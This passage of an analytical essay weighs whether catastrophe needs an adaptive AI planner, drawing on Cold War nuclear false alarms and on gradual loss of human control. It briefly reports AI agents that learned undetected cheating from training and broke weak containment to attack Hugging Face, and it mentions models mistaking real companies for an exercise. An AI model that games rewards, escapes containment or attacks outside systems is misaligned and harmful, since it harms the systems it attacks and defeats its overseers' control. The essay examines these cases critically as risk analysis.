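On 9 November 1979, computers at the headquarters of the North American air-defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack, because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show missiles that did not exist, in numbers that kept changing. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars and found no attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five.

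None of these computers could launch a missile. If somebody had connected them to the missiles, a misplaced training exercise or a broken chip could have started a nuclear war and killed hundreds of millions of people. This is a counterexample to the premise that every catastrophe needs new, adaptive planning, because the software could have been as simple as a worm. It does not conflict with Vermeer's claim about accidents, which was about extinction.

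A critic can rightly reply that the missiles took a great deal of planning. Engineers spent decades learning how to make them fly and choosing their targets, and Stuxnet also depended on the understanding of the people who built it. But the missile engineers had not planned a war that began with a broken chip. Once people have built a weapon that works, a machine can set it off without any of the knowledge that went into making it.

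The false alarms also show that a lack of understanding can make a system more dangerous, contrary to the critic's view. Petrov knew what a real attack would look like and why a country would launch one. The satellite system had no such knowledge to check its report against, so it could not detect that the report was absurd. Anthropic's models were similarly dangerous when they mistook real companies for part of an exercise.

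The critic can better reply that nobody made the connection. Both governments left the decision to people, so the catastrophe remains hypothetical. Those people's caution was essential, but it could have failed. To use an invented figure, if an officer would dismiss a false alarm nine times out of ten, the chance of dismissing three in a row is about 73 per cent (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The American officers could check other sensors, so their real chance may have been much better. An AI adviser could lower that chance without being connected to any missile, if officers came to trust its reports and stopped checking them.

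### Losing control without a takeover

The definition of catastrophe includes the permanent loss of human control, which might not require an AI to plan either. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how it could happen gradually. People hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems are fast and usually right. Over time they lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and then the means to take those decisions back. No single AI has to seek power, and there may never be a disaster that alerts people to the danger.

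Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone does not lead to this result, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems, or keep institutions that can replace them. A bank or an army might be unable to return to human decisions without falling behind its competitors, which would explain why none of them does so alone. It is harder to see why governments could never agree to do so together. An AI that resisted them would explain it, but then the catastrophe would require a planner.

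So this route explains a long loss of control better than a permanent one. The nuclear case is stronger because it needs only minutes and the deaths are irreversible.

### Danger without a will

The Breakthrough Journal article accepts much of this, and doubts that AI is about to become conscious or act on its own motives. But it argues that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage", and that the debate about rebellious machines has distracted people from misuse. Its writers say they have no special expertise in AI. Their background is in judging claims of environmental disaster, where they learned to examine each step on the way to the predicted outcome.

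One explanation of the attack on Hugging Face involves no will on the agents' part. Training had rewarded the agents for cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, and the barrier around them was weak. The agents applied what they had learned to a new situation. On this view, better training and containment would have prevented the attack.

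That may well be right, but it supports weaker conclusions about future AI than the writers suppose. An agent that learns tactics from reward and combines them in new situations has some capacity for adaptive planning, whether or not it has motives. The writers object that "misalignment" is incoherent because people apply it both to a model that follows harmful instructions and to one that ignores instructions. Those are different failures, but engineers can try to prevent each. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something nobody had asked them to do, so their case was not one of misuse.

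The idea that catastrophe needs no planner therefore supports part of the concern about AI. AI that cannot plan in the physical world could still contribute to a catastrophe, because people can do that planning and some weapons need no further planning. The practical precautions are to restrict who can use the most dangerous abilities and to keep software away from the controls of those weapons.

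These examples do not support the fear of an AI that pursues a catastrophe by itself. The chip that failed in 1980 had no goal, and an AI that carries out a government's plan is serving the government's goal. The critic can narrow the second premise to say that an AI acting alone, against people who resist it, would need adaptive planning to cause a catastrophe. Human misuse and the false alarms are not counterexamples to this narrower premise, and someone who expects such an AI still has to show that it could plan well enough.
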